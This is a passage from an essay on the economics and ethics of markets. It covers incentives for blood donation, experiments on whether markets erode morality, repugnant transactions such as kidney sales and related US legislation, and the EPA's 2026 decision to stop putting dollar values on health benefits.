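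*Rewarding Altruism*, by Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, reports on their largest trial, which involved nearly 100,000 people. Those who were offered rewards were more likely to give blood and to bring other people with them. Some changed where they gave or brought a donation forward, so donations dipped briefly after the offer ended, but the overall effect was still positive. A hospital would overestimate the benefit if it counted only the weeks of the offer, and might mistake the dip for crowding out if it counted only the weeks after it.

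The same economists studied nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives. Blattman, in *Markets in bloody everything*, quotes their finding that rewards increased donations without raising the share of donors who were ineligible to give. But a substantial part of the increase came from people who left nearby drives that offered no reward. If a drive gains ten donors and four of them would otherwise have given in the next town, the total number of donors rises by only six. This displacement hurts unpaid drives, as critics of markets might expect, but the donors who move are still willing to give.

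Independent researchers have found similar effects. Goette and Stutzer's *Blood Donations and Incentives* reports a three-month trial with more than 10,000 previous donors. Lottery tickets increased donations, especially among less motivated donors, and donations did not fall afterwards. University of Toronto Mississauga's *Economic incentives increase blood donations with no safety effects, says UTM research* describes a larger reward in Italy, where a paid day off work raised annual donations by 40 percent.

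Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues compared economic rewards with information and social recognition as ways to attract blood donors in Argentina, in *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*. Only the more valuable economic rewards brought in more donors, and the blood was no less safe or usable. This weakens the idea that social recognition can replace payment, at least in a country with few voluntary donors.

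These trials are strong evidence against the claim that rewards generally reduce the supply of blood, but they do not test everything Titmuss opposed. A Red Cross gift card is a small addition to a voluntary system, and a donor can easily see it as a thank-you. In the system Titmuss described, commercial blood banks bought blood from poor people who needed the cash. Clinics in the United States and Canada pay people for plasma, the liquid part of blood, so payment can secure a supply. But this alone does not show how many people would have given plasma without payment.

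### When crowding out appears

The size of the payment matters in several of these studies. The smallest bonus in the intelligence-test experiment produced the worst results, while larger rewards for blood brought in more donors. Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a large enough fine would have made the parents punctual. But size alone does not predict the outcome. Lottery tickets, a modest reward, worked, while residents in Switzerland rejected yearly payments that were meant to be substantial.

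The effect of payment also depends on who receives the offer. Bénabou and Tirole cite an older study by William Upton in which money attracted new blood donors but reduced donations from people who had regularly given for free. Goette and Stutzer's lottery tickets worked best on less motivated donors. Someone who already gives regularly can give only slightly more, and she has more of the original motive to lose. Offering payment to everyone could therefore reduce donations in a town full of committed donors but increase them in a town with hardly any.

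Incentives can also backfire when they show distrust. Bénabou and Tirole describe laboratory experiments in which workers made less effort when their contracts threatened fines for poor performance, and another in which participants became less generous after the person in charge removed their most selfish options. Offering blood donors a lottery ticket does not show such distrust.

Bénabou and Tirole also cite extensive evidence that incentives work in ordinary jobs. An employee who expects a wage loses no credit by accepting it. Crowding out is a greater risk where people have been acting from duty or kindness, where others can see what they do, and where the payment is too small to offset the motivation it weakens. These are tendencies, and the blood trials show that even gifts between strangers do not always follow them.

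### The experiment with mice

Other researchers have studied whether trading weakens people's moral restraint. In the best-known experiment, the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people in Bonn money to let a laboratory mouse be killed. According to the University of Bonn's *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), the mice were surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have killed, and the researchers bought and cared for the ones that participants saved.

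Some participants chose between receiving 10 euros and saving a mouse's life. Others bargained in pairs over how to divide 20 euros, and if they agreed, the mouse died. A third group traded in a market with many buyers and sellers. Of those who chose individually, 45.9 percent were willing to let the mouse die for 10 euros or less, compared with 72.2 percent of sellers who bargained in pairs.

Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. They suggested that traders can share the guilt, concentrate on getting a good deal and see others breaking the same moral rule. In a large market, a trader can also tell herself that if she doesn't sell, someone else will. For goods without moral significance, they found only small differences between individual choices and markets, which suggests that bargaining alone did not make people accept lower prices.

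Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued that Falk and Szech had labelled the conditions the wrong way round. Most shoppers see a price and decide whether to pay it, without bargaining, as when they choose between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate. On this view, the individual choice was the real market, and people cared more about the mouse in that condition.

They are right that two people bargaining over a known sum do not represent markets in general. But a choice at a fixed price can also occur outside a market, as when a government offers compensation to a resident. Calling such a choice a market does not show that markets strengthen morality, just as Falk and Szech did not show that markets weaken it by calling the bargaining a market.

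Breyer and Weimann's second objection is that, if one counts the mice that died, the share was about the same in the individual choices (45.9 percent) as in the paired bargaining (47.7 percent). Falk and Szech had replied that if people kept their individual standards, both members of a pair would be willing to accept 10 euros only 21.1 percent of the time (0.459 × 0.459), so far fewer mice should have died. Breyer and Weimann pointed out that a deal does not require both people to accept 10 euros, because someone who wants 16 can trade with someone who is content with 4.

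Counting deaths is the right way to judge what happened to the mice but is less useful for judging what happened to the participants, since a person can become more willing to accept a death without finding anyone to trade with. The third objection weakens Falk and Szech's conclusion more. It is that the conditions differed in several ways at once, including how the participants settled the price, how many people shared the decision and how many times they made it.

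### Repetition or the market

*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir 2020) reports an experiment designed to separate the effect of the market from the effect of repetition. Participants could share up to 20 Swiss francs or have the researchers donate 60 francs to pay for an operation for a leprosy patient in India. In a separate group of 62 people, 61 expected most others to find taking the money socially unacceptable.

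Some participants decided alone which divisions of the money they would accept, while others bargained with a partner. In each group, some did one round and others did ten, knowing that the researchers would count only one. The table shows the share willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Decided alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargained with a partner | 41.8% | 74.5% |

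Falk and Szech had in effect compared people who decided alone once with people who bargained ten times. Bartling and colleagues got almost the same result when they made that comparison, 41.2 percent against 74.5 percent. But bargaining made hardly any difference when the number of rounds was the same, and the gap of about five points over ten rounds was not statistically significant. They concluded that repetition, not the market, had caused the decline.

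"Decline" is a slightly misleading word for what they found. The ten-round figures use the lowest price each person accepted in any round, so one lapse was enough to count. Using each person's median price instead lowers the figures to 57.1 percent for those who decided alone and 56.6 percent for those who bargained, still higher than in a single round. But the average did not get steadily worse over the ten rounds, so people were not gradually losing their moral values.

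About 40 percent of those who decided alone ten times named the same price every time. Among the rest, 42.1 percent would take 10 francs or less in their strictest round, about the same as people who decided only once, but 89.5 percent would do so in their most lenient round. One possible explanation is moral licensing, in which people who have behaved well feel entitled to behave worse later. A person who faces the same moral choice every day, inside or outside a market, may be more at risk of lapsing than someone who faces it once.

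Bartling and colleagues leave open the possibility that markets sometimes weaken morality. Their experiment used pairs, so it did not test the excuse that someone else would make the trade anyway. That excuse requires many traders, and it could matter a great deal in a market for stolen goods or conflict diamonds.

### Competition and trade across societies

Competition is another feature of markets that might make people behave worse. In *Competition and Moral Behavior*, Huber and colleagues (2023) asked many research teams to design their own experiments on this question and ran 45 of the designs with about 18,000 participants. Overall, competition made behavior slightly worse, but the results varied a lot between designs. It is therefore unwise to draw a general conclusion about markets from any single experiment, including the one with mice.

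The study also tested competition in general. People compete for prizes, promotions and votes without selling anything, and a shopkeeper in a remote village may have no competitors. Evidence that rivalry encourages cheating is a reason to watch competitive markets closely, but it does not show that selling causes the cheating.

By contrast, when Henrich and colleagues compared whole societies in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), they found that people in societies with more market exchange tended to show more concern for fairness in experiments. People who regularly trade with strangers may learn to treat them fairly. But communities that already trusted strangers may have found it easier to develop markets, or law and schooling may have encouraged both markets and fairness.

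These findings can all be true. A society might need norms of fair dealing before strangers can trade at all, while certain trades still give people excuses to ignore a third party who gets hurt. Fairness towards a trading partner is a different virtue from concern for someone outside the deal. The leprosy patient was not part of the trade, so norms that protect buyers from cheating sellers would not have helped him.

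### From harm to wrongness

These studies can test claims about the effects of payment, such as that it reduces donations or makes blood unsafe. Brennan and Jaworski could accept every well-supported case of crowding out as a reason to design a payment differently, or even to withhold it in a particular place, without agreeing that selling blood is wrong in itself.

The objection that payment changes what a gift of blood means could be right even if payment increased the supply. Researchers could test for such a change by checking whether people who receive rewards later become less willing to help strangers in other ways, or whether unpaid donors start to think less of their own gifts. But even clear evidence of a change would not settle whether the old attitude was worth more than the extra blood.

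The same gap appears in the day-care study. Lateness more than doubled, which the owners presumably disliked, but most of the burden fell on the teachers, who had to stay with the children more often while the owners received the fines. If the centres had offered the teachers overtime at a rate they were glad to accept, the extra hours might have suited everybody. A critic who still objected would have to explain why parents should depend on a teacher's patience rather than pay for her time.

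## Repugnant transactions and what bans achieve

The economist Alvin Roth calls a trade repugnant if some people want to make it and others want to prevent them. In his work designing markets and matching systems, he often found that people rejected a workable exchange because it seemed improper. In *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007), Roth argues that economists should treat this reaction like a technical obstacle. Transplants from pigs would end the shortage of human kidneys, but nobody expects to make them work by arguing for their benefits. In his view, arguing for the gains from trade is just as unlikely to bring about a kidney market quickly.

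### How money changes the reaction

People often accept a transaction as a gift or a swap but find it repugnant once money is involved. They have long admired lending, adoption and organ donation while condemning interest, payments to birth mothers and organ sales. Whether payment is allowed can also depend on the recipient. When Roth wrote, a woman in California or Massachusetts could sell her eggs to an infertile couple but could only donate them to a researcher.

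Roth finds three worries behind this pattern. The first is that putting a price on something turns it into an impersonal object, and the second is that a large sum will coerce the poor. These two roughly match the corruption and fairness objections. The third is that allowing an acceptable payment will lead to worse practices, such as welfare offices counting a spare kidney as an asset.

Removing money from an exchange does not always make it acceptable, however. Roth and his colleagues proposed a school assignment system to Boston that would have let two families trade the priority each had at an older sibling's school, to the benefit of both. The city refused because it gave siblings priority so that they could attend the same school, not so that families could trade it.

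### Repugnance across time and place

In 1998 Californians voted by 60 to 40 percent to stop restaurants from serving horse meat, which people in parts of Europe eat. The law still allowed people to kill horses for other purposes, so it was not about cruelty or food safety. Other transactions have become more accepted. Charging interest on loans, which Christians once widely condemned, is now routine in most countries, though Islamic law is commonly understood to forbid it. Life insurance became respectable in the nineteenth century.

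Other trades have become less acceptable. Many Europeans once paid for their passage to America by selling years of their labour, but American law now forbids such contracts even for volunteers. Krawiec (2009), in *Show Me the Money*, notes that paying someone to fight in one's place was legal in the Civil War but unthinkable by the First World War.

Surrogacy shows how technology can change which transactions people find repugnant. In the Baby M case, the surrogate, Mary Beth Whitehead, was the child's genetic mother. A surrogate can also carry an embryo unrelated to her, and the pregnancy is much the same. Roth observes that a largely unregulated American market grew up for this second kind of surrogacy, while paying a genetic mother for her child remained widely repugnant.

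### The kidney shortage and the law

Most people can live with one kidney, so a healthy person can donate the other. The US National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 forbids anyone to transfer an organ for "valuable consideration", but it lets donors recover expenses such as travel. A Council of Europe protocol similarly prohibits financial gain from the body and its parts, while allowing compensation for lost earnings.

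American surgeons transplanted 27,573 kidneys in 2025, 6,521 of them from living donors, according to UNOS's *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip*. In July 2026 the American Kidney Fund (2026) reported that over 97,000 people were waiting for a kidney and that 11 died each day, or about 4,000 a year. Campaigners for paying donors often cite a higher number. Hawaii Business' *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Prevent Kidney Deaths by Compensating Donors* gives about 10,000 deaths a year, which may include people who left the list because they had become too ill for surgery.

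The 2025 total was slightly below the 2024 total. The Kidney Transplant Collaborative (2026), which campaigns for more living donation, attributes the fall to a loss of trust after reports that hospitals had prepared to remove organs from patients who then showed signs of life. Some people took their names off donor registers. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it. If the explanation is right, a payment scheme that made people suspicious of hospitals could deter some donors as well as attract others.

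### How a paired exchange works

Suppose two patients each have a willing donor whose kidney they cannot use.

| Patient | Patient's blood type | Willing donor | Donor's blood type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | A | Ben, her husband | B |
| Carlos | B | Dina, his sister | A |

Alice's body would attack a type B kidney, and Carlos's would attack a type A one. Both pairs join an exchange programme, which records their blood types and other medical details and searches for pairs that fit. It finds that Dina could give to Alice and Ben to Carlos. Laboratories then test each patient's blood for antibodies that would cause rejection of the new donor's kidney. If the tests go well, surgeons usually carry out all four operations at about the same time, because otherwise Ben could change his mind after Alice had received Dina's kidney. Nobody could force him to give, and Carlos would still need a kidney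 after his sister had given hers away.

A chain avoids this problem by starting with someone who gives a kidney to a stranger and asks for nothing in return. Each pair then receives a kidney before it gives one. If a donor backs out, the next patient loses an expected kidney, but no pair has given one without receiving one.

Kidney exchange aroused so little repugnance that Congress amended the 1984 law in 2007 to clarify that it was legal. But it directly helps mainly patients who can bring a donor. SRTR, the American transplant registry, reports that non-white and publicly insured patients have less access to kidneys from living donors. Patients cannot buy a place in a chain, as Satz noted, but they can get one much more easily if they have healthy friends and relatives who can afford time off work.

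### Iran's paid system

Iran has allowed regulated payments to living kidney donors since 1988. A patients' association introduces donors to patients, the government pays the donor a fixed sum, and the patient usually adds a negotiated amount. Two Iranian doctors, Ahad Ghods and Shekoufeh Savaj, reported that the system had eliminated the waiting list by 1999. Critics reply that some patients never reached the list and that most donors were poor.

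Ghods and Savaj also thought that paying strangers had relieved the pressure on patients' relatives to donate. This complicates the fairness objection, because a sister who feels unable to refuse her family may be less free than a stranger who accepts money. Iran's experience is good evidence that payment can bring in many kidneys, but much weaker evidence that sellers end up better off.

### American proposals to reward donors

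American lawmakers have found it easier to protect donors from losses than to let them gain.

| Measure | What a living donor would receive | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Living Donor Protection Act | Job-protected leave and protection from discrimination by insurers | Reportedly through the Senate; still needs the House |
| Living Organ Donor Tax Credit Act | Up to $5,000 for costs that nobody else has reimbursed | Proposed |
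| Michigan's tax credit | Up to $10,000 for costs such as travel and lost wages | In force from the 2025 tax year |
| End Kidney Deaths Act | $50,000 over five years for giving to a stranger | In committee in the House |

The PKD Foundation (2026), a patients' group, said the Senate had passed the Living Donor Protection Act by unanimous consent. EconoTimes' *GPO Record Lists No Senate Passage Action for Living Donor Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that the official record did not yet show the vote. Niskanen Center's *Saving lives and money by incentivizing living organ donation* describes the $5,000 proposal, and FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan enacts living donor $10,000 tax credit* explains Michigan's scheme, which requires donors to keep their receipts.

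The *End Kidney Deaths Act* (2025) would go much further. It would give a donor a refundable tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years, whatever the donation had cost. To qualify, she could not know who would receive her kidney or any other organ given in connection with her gift. Ben would therefore get nothing, because he gives so that his wife can have a kidney. The Act would cover operations from 2027 to 2036. LegiScan lists 30 Democratic and 18 Republican sponsors.

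The bill also declares that the credit is not "valuable consideration", but in ordinary terms a person who receives $50,000 for a kidney has been paid. Krawiec reports psychological research suggesting that people readily accept devices that hide a trade between money and something they regard as sacred, and calling the payment a tax credit may be one such device. The design does answer some real objections. The patient pays nothing to the donor, so rich patients cannot outbid poor ones, and the delay makes the offer less tempting to someone who needs cash immediately. But the scheme closely resembles the state buying kidneys at a fixed price, which Agmon distinguishes from a market, so it does not satisfy those who object to any payment for a body part.

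Honouring organ donors attracts less opposition than paying them. Canada's Senate has unanimously approved a medal for living donors, according to Western Standard's *Senate unanimously passes bill to award national medals to living organ donors*. The bill's sponsor, who had donated an organ himself, told Parliament it was a good thing that donors were not paid.

### What the public would accept

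Julio Elias, Nicola Lacetera and Mario Macis tested how firmly Americans hold these views in a survey experiment with 3,417 people, published in 2015. Of those who received no extra information, 52 percent accepted payments for organs, compared with 72 percent of those who first read how payment could relieve the shortage.

Their 2019 study asked 2,666 Americans to judge payment systems that would produce different numbers of extra transplants. Many supported or opposed payment regardless of how many transplants it would bring. About a fifth would switch to supporting it if the increase was large enough. Respondents particularly disliked systems in which the patient paid the donor directly, which they considered unfair.

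That last result supports Satz's suspicion that many objections to kidney sales are about inequality, since the donor gives up the same organ whoever pays. It does not explain why some people opposed payment however many transplants it would produce. They may believe selling an organ is wrong in itself, or they may have doubted the researchers' figures. Survey answers also have no consequences for the people who give them, and a voter who accepts payment in principle might still react badly to a news story about a donor who died.

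### What happens to a trade after a ban

A ban can end a trade, especially when buyers have other options or the law makes the trade hard to complete. Californian diners who can't buy horse meat can order beef, and the secret ballot deters vote buyers because they can't check how someone voted. Kidney patients have a much stronger reason to keep looking for a seller. India outlawed kidney sales in 1994, yet the trade continued, and patients from rich countries have travelled abroad to buy organs. Roth quotes the anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes, who found that kidneys in the illegal trade generally moved from poorer people to richer ones.

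Illegality also changes who gets the money. The patient would pay $100,000, and the woman would sell for $30,000. In a legal market with competing buyers, she might get much of the $70,000 difference. If the trade is illegal, the two need a broker to find each other, and he can charge the patient $95,000 and give her $31,000. If he gives her only $5,000 after the operation, she cannot sue him without admitting a crime.

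A ban works better when it comes with another source of supply. British anatomy schools in the 1820s bought corpses from grave robbers because the law gave them only the bodies of executed murderers. The Anatomy Act of 1832 undercut the robbers by making many more bodies legally available. But most of these had gone unclaimed in workhouses and hospitals, so they came mainly from the poor, who received nothing.

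Krawiec has made a similar complaint about "no payment" rules, which often restrain the supplier while everyone else gets paid. An American society of fertility doctors used to advise clinics that paying an egg donor more than $5,000 required justification and that paying more than $10,000 was inappropriate. The society presented the limits as protection for women, but Krawiec saw an agreement among buyers to hold down a price. Nobody had limited what the clinics charged. The society dropped the figures in 2016 to settle a lawsuit by donors. In a transplant, too, the surgeon, hospital and drug company all earn money, and the law forbids only the donor to profit. A defender of the rule can answer that a surgeon sells her work and not part of her body. That is a real difference, but the defender has to show that it justifies barring only the donor from profit, and can't suggest that transplants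 are free of commerce.

### Whether bad sales justify a ban

Evidence that sellers suffer seems to be the strongest reason to forbid kidney sales. A 2002 study of sellers in Chennai, India, found that most regretted the sale, had worse health afterwards and were no better off financially. In *A Mistake in the Commodification Debate*, Semrau accepts these findings for the sake of argument but denies that they support a ban.

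Whether a ban helps sellers depends on how they would fare without the market. Suppose selling a kidney lowers a man's welfare by 10 points. If his next best option is dangerous work that would lower it by 25, a ban leaves him 15 points worse off, even though every kidney sale is harmful. Such cases are most likely among the most desperate people, because even their best option may be bad. A ban based on the harm to sellers may therefore do the most damage to the people it is meant to protect.

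Semrau admits that nobody knows what the sellers would have done instead. Some might have borrowed from a relative or left the debt unpaid, and ended up better off. His argument shows that the Chennai study cannot by itself justify a ban, but it gives no reason to expect legal sales to help.

Satz's verdict on kidneys fits the comparison he asks for. She thinks regulation could partly address sellers' ignorance and unequal access to the organs. She thinks the strongest argument against a market is its effect on people who do not want to sell. In parts of India where many people sold kidneys, moneylenders began to treat a borrower's kidney as security. A woman who could once have borrowed without pledging a kidney may then have to pledge one. If so, closing the market improves her next best option, and Semrau's 25-point loss may shrink or disappear. Satz's case for a ban is therefore strong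 where lenders press the poor to sell, and weaker against a public scheme that screens donors and prevents creditors from claiming the reward.

### Disgust as evidence

Some opponents would keep the ban even if all these problems were solved. The bioethicist Leon Kass gave the best-known defence of such revulsion in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, a 1997 essay against human cloning. He granted that revulsion is not an argument and that people have lost some revulsions without harm. But he thought that in crucial cases it expresses a wisdom that reasoned argument cannot fully express. Few people can fully justify their horror at incest between a father and his adult daughter or at eating human flesh, and Kass did not think this made their horror suspect.

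The philosopher Martha Nussbaum distrusts disgust. In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), she argues that it is a fear of contamination and of reminders that people are animals, and that societies have directed it at Jews, women, gay men and lower castes. Anger at a wrong, by contrast, involves a claim about harm that other people can check. In an earlier essay on taking money for bodily services, she pointed out that people once thought it shameful to sing opera for pay, much as many now think prostitution shameful.

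Some repugnance is a prejudice that people outgrow, but the revulsion against slavery, once an ordinary trade in many societies, was an improvement. People can defend that revulsion by describing what slavery did to the enslaved, while nobody could give an equally good account of what a paid singer did wrong.

Dwarf-tossing, in which a large person throws a small one for entertainment, is a harder test because the person thrown may want the job. A French performer challenged local bans before the United Nations Human Rights Committee, arguing that there was no other work for him and that dignity consisted in having a job. He lost because the committee accepted that France could protect human dignity as part of public order. Robeyns (2012), in *Roth and Satz on repugnant/noxious markets*, suggests that people commonly find the game repugnant because it uses a person's physical vulnerability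 to turn him into an object. This reason is better than disgust alone because the performer can dispute it, as he did.

Disgust at kidney sales can likewise prompt people to look for something wrong with them, and they may find it in a moneylender's threats or a broker's fraud. Roth adds a test for those who feel no disgust. Most arguments for letting a well-informed adult sell a kidney also support letting him sell an eye, an arm or his heart. A supporter of kidney sales can reply that selling a heart would kill the donor, whereas a healthy donor usually lives well with one kidney. But people also live with one eye, so a supporter who would forbid selling an eye has to explain how much harm is too much.

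## Whether shadow prices commodify goods that are never sold

Hospital planners can price a transplant even where the law forbids kidney sales, and governments put monetary values on early deaths, asthma attacks and clean rivers when they decide how strictly to regulate roads, factories and power plants. These calculations don't involve buying or selling, so a critic has to object to the price itself.

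### How an agency prices what nobody sells

Economists start from willingness to pay, the most a person would pay to gain something, and willingness to accept, the least she would take to part with it (her reservation price).

One method, called revealed preference, estimates these sums from the price of something people do buy that includes the good. Nobody sells clean air, but an economist can compare the prices of similar houses in smoggy and clear parts of Los Angeles. Economists can use wages in the same way. If two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,300 more, the workers who choose it accept $1,300 for that risk.

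The other method, called stated preference, is to ask people what they would pay. A survey might describe a plan to clean up a river and ask whether the respondent would vote for it if it added $50 to her taxes. Surveys can cover goods that don't affect any market, such as a wilderness that people value but never visit. The drawback is that respondents don't have to pay what they say they would.

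The best-known shadow price is the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying from a pollutant, and each would pay $130 to remove it. Together they would pay $13 million to remove a risk that would kill one of them on average, so the value of a statistical life is $13 million.

The $13 million value of a statistical life summarises what people will pay for small reductions in risk when nobody knows who would otherwise die. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, stress that it is not the value of a human life. It does not imply that anyone would agree to die for that sum, because the payment people demand for accepting a risk rises much faster than the risk itself once death becomes likely. It also does not measure what a person earns or what she means to her family,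 and it sets no limit on what rescuers should spend to reach a trapped miner.

The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million in analyses with a base year of 2025. The method comes from its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), which gave $9.1 million for 2012, and the department has since adjusted that figure for inflation and growth in real incomes. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value preventing the death of anyone under 18 at twice the adult figure, or up to about $26 million. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the commission withdrew that guidance from 24 February 2026. Parents' feelings about their children presumably did not change between the two decisions, so an official value is partly a policy choice.

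### Whose choices count, and how much money they have

Kelman argues in *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981) that revealed preferences come from unrepresentative people. An employer with ten dangerous jobs to fill needs to pay only enough to attract the ten workers who mind the danger least or have the fewest alternatives, though everyone else might want far more. Similarly, house prices near an airport reflect the choices of people who can tolerate the noise. Anderson adds that a worker who takes a dangerous job to feed his children does not necessarily think others are entitled to value his safety at his wage premium.

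Kelman also points out that most people demand much more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. Suppose a homeowner would pay $5,000 to save her mountain view but would want $30,000 to give it up, and a developer would gain $15,000 by blocking it. If the view is hers by right, her $30,000 loss exceeds his gain and he should not build. If he has the right to build, the $5,000 she would pay is too little to stop him. An analyst therefore cannot use the calculation to decide who has the right, and has to settle that first.

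Willingness to pay also depends on income. If people who earn $150,000 would pay $260 to remove the 1-in-100,000 risk, and people who earn $30,000 would pay $52, the value of a statistical life would be $26 million in the first group and $5.2 million in the second. A government that used separate figures would then have a reason to put the incinerator near the poor.

American agencies generally avoid this by using one average value for everyone. The legal scholar Matthew Adler, who defends a version of cost-benefit analysis, would go further and give more weight to a poor person's dollar. If the weight is inversely proportional to income, $52 from the poorer group counts as much as $260 from the richer one. Either method answers the objection when others pay for the protection. But Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, has pointed out that poor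 people may pay for a rule themselves, through higher prices or lower wages. A rule that costs each of them $130 for a benefit they value at $52 may leave them worse off by their own judgment.

### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff thinks economists who measure willingness to pay are asking the wrong question, even if they measure it perfectly. He described asking his students about a ski resort that Disney planned for Mineral King, a valley in California's Sierra Nevada. Far more of them expected to visit the resort than the untouched valley, yet nearly all thought the government was wrong to approve it. As consumers they wanted to ski, but as citizens they had a view about what the country should do with its wilderness. Economists could use a survey to find that one student would pay $20 to stop the resort, but they would be treating her view as a taste, without testing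 whether her reasons were good.

Anderson makes a similar distinction, and Kelman applies it to safety. People who take risks in private may still want public decisions to show more respect for life than their own choices do, just as a person with racial prejudices can support laws against discrimination. Inferring public values from private purchases assumes that this wish does not matter.

The objection is strongest where people disagree about what a good is for, as they do about wilderness. It is weaker for small risks to one's own health, since people can properly decide as consumers how much of their own money to spend on a safer car. Citizens also need to know what their choices would cost. Shrader-Frechette (2025) replies to Sagoff and others in *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis* that the method can serve environmentalists, and it could do so as evidence in a public debate.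 Kelman himself accepts modest efforts to estimate benefits and costs, but he opposes putting dollar values on things nobody trades.

### Whether pricing misdescribes a right

Suppose a factory's emissions will kill one person and its owners will gain $14 million. At $13 million per statistical life, the benefits exceed the costs by $1 million, so the emissions pass the Kaldor-Hicks test, which does not require the owners to pay anyone. The economist Frank Ackerman and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling object that nobody can buy the right to kill a person for a few million dollars, so it is a mistake to treat the death as a cost that a large enough profit can outweigh. Kelman likewise argues that people with asthma may have a right not to be sacrificed so that others can live a little better. He quotes a steelworkers' union's response to a question about the cost of protecting its members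 from carcinogens, which was that nobody had prepared an inflation report on the Emancipation Proclamation.

Kelman's appeal to rights is persuasive when a factory poisons a known neighbour, but it is harder to apply to soot. Hubbell and Krupnick report that scientific reviews support a linear relationship between fine particles and deaths, with no safe threshold. If so, a right against any added risk would forbid nearly all burning of fuel. Kelman does not think rights are absolute, so someone still has to decide how much protection this one gives.

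A right could still affect how the risk is shared. One expected death can come from a 1-in-100,000 risk to each of 100,000 people or from a 1-in-1,000 risk to each of the 1,000 people who live beside the plant. With a fixed value of a statistical life, the two cost the same, so the total leaves out the complaint those 1,000 people have about each bearing a much higher risk.

In a published reply to Kelman, DeLong argued that an agency doesn't have to be utilitarian to use cost-benefit analysis, because the method can help it promote whatever values it holds. An agency could first rule out options that cause certain harms, then compare the rest in dollars. This works if officials may reject the option with the highest total, but much less well if they have to choose it.

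### People who refuse to name a sum

Some people refuse to answer when a survey asks what they would pay to save a species or accept for its loss. Researchers call these refusals protest responses and often exclude them. Suppose 60 of 100 people offer an average of $20 and the other 40 refuse. The average is $20 if researchers exclude the refusals and $12 if they count them as zero, although some of the 40 may care about the species more than anyone else does. If the survey asks about compensation instead, and people refuse because no sum would be enough, they have no reservation price, so there is no correct figure to enter for them.

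Tetlock and his colleagues studied a related reaction in experiments published in 2000. Participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. They condemned him if he chose the other needs. They also thought less of him for saving the boy if he deliberated for a long time first. When he had to choose between two sick boys, long deliberation made them think better of him. Tetlock calls the choice between the boy and the hospital's other needs a taboo trade-off, because it sets something sacred against money, and the choice between the two boys a tragic trade-off.

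Condemning someone for even considering a trade makes sense in some relationships. Someone who works out what he would charge to betray a friend has already failed as a friend, even if he decides against it. But a hospital administrator has to consider that the $1 million needed to save one child could pay for nurses who would save others. If Tetlock's story had mentioned those other children, the choice would have looked tragic instead of taboo, even though the sums were the same. His results are good evidence of how people judge officials but poor evidence of how officials should decide. They also suggest why an official might prefer to hide a calculation she has to make.

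### Prices that budgets imply

Defenders of shadow prices reply that a decision still implies a price when regulators refuse to state one. In Kelman's own example, regulators who spend $1 billion to save 100 lives are in effect valuing a life at $10 million or more. Kelman answers that the regulators weighed the case as a whole and did not use this figure, which someone else calculated afterwards.

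He is right about the reasoning, but the division can still expose a mistake. If an agency has $150 million and chooses a rule that saves 10 lives over one that saves 15, five people die needlessly. Sunstein thinks such mistakes are common because the public worries about vivid dangers and neglects dull ones, and he values cost-benefit analysis partly as a correction. But the agency could have caught this mistake by counting lives. It needs a price, or an equivalent judgement, only when it compares deaths with something else, such as asthma attacks or the cost of electricity.

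Another reply is that giving a good a shadow price can protect it when it would otherwise be valued at zero. Events in 2026 tested this claim in an unusual way.

### The Environmental Protection Agency in 2026

In its analysis of a new rule for gas turbines, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) stated that its past estimates had given the public a false sense of precision, so it would stop putting a money value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone until it had enough confidence in its models. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) dates the change to 12 January, when EPA released the analysis. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) describes an internal email applying the new language to all proposals from the agency's air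 office.

Reports of the change are therefore accurate about the dollar values. Some headlines also suggested that the agency now ignored health. The agency denies this, and a spokesperson told Axios (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026) that not monetizing a health effect is different from not valuing it. The table shows how the agency reported the turbine rule's main effects, with money totals for 2025 to 2032 at a 3 percent discount rate.

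| Effect of the rule | How EPA reported it |
|---|---|
| Cost of stricter limits for some turbines | $19.4 million |
| Savings from a looser limit for large, efficient turbines | $53.2 million to $106.4 million |
| Nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and fine particles | 41 to 88 tons more in 2027, but 15 to 296 tons less in 2032 |
| Deaths and illness | Described in words, with no estimate |

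The agency concluded that the rule would save between $33.8 million and $87.0 million. That total includes no value for health, which has the same effect on the sum as valuing it at zero dollars. Richard Revesz, an environmental lawyer quoted in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), said that benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore when the costs to industry still have one.

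Uncertainty does not justify treating the savings and the health effects so differently. The savings depend on the assumption that companies will build two to four of the efficient turbines every five years, and the agency lacked data on the cost of some of the controls. It still gave a range for the savings and could have done the same for health. Joseph Goffman, who ran the air office under President Biden, suggested this, as Hirji reports in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits in setting*. Ashford (1981) had warned in *Alternatives to Cost-Benefit Analysis in Regulatory Decisions* that costs are easier to express than benefits but no more certain. The agency also counted 30 years of fuel savings for each new turbine, while its emissions table stopped at 2032.

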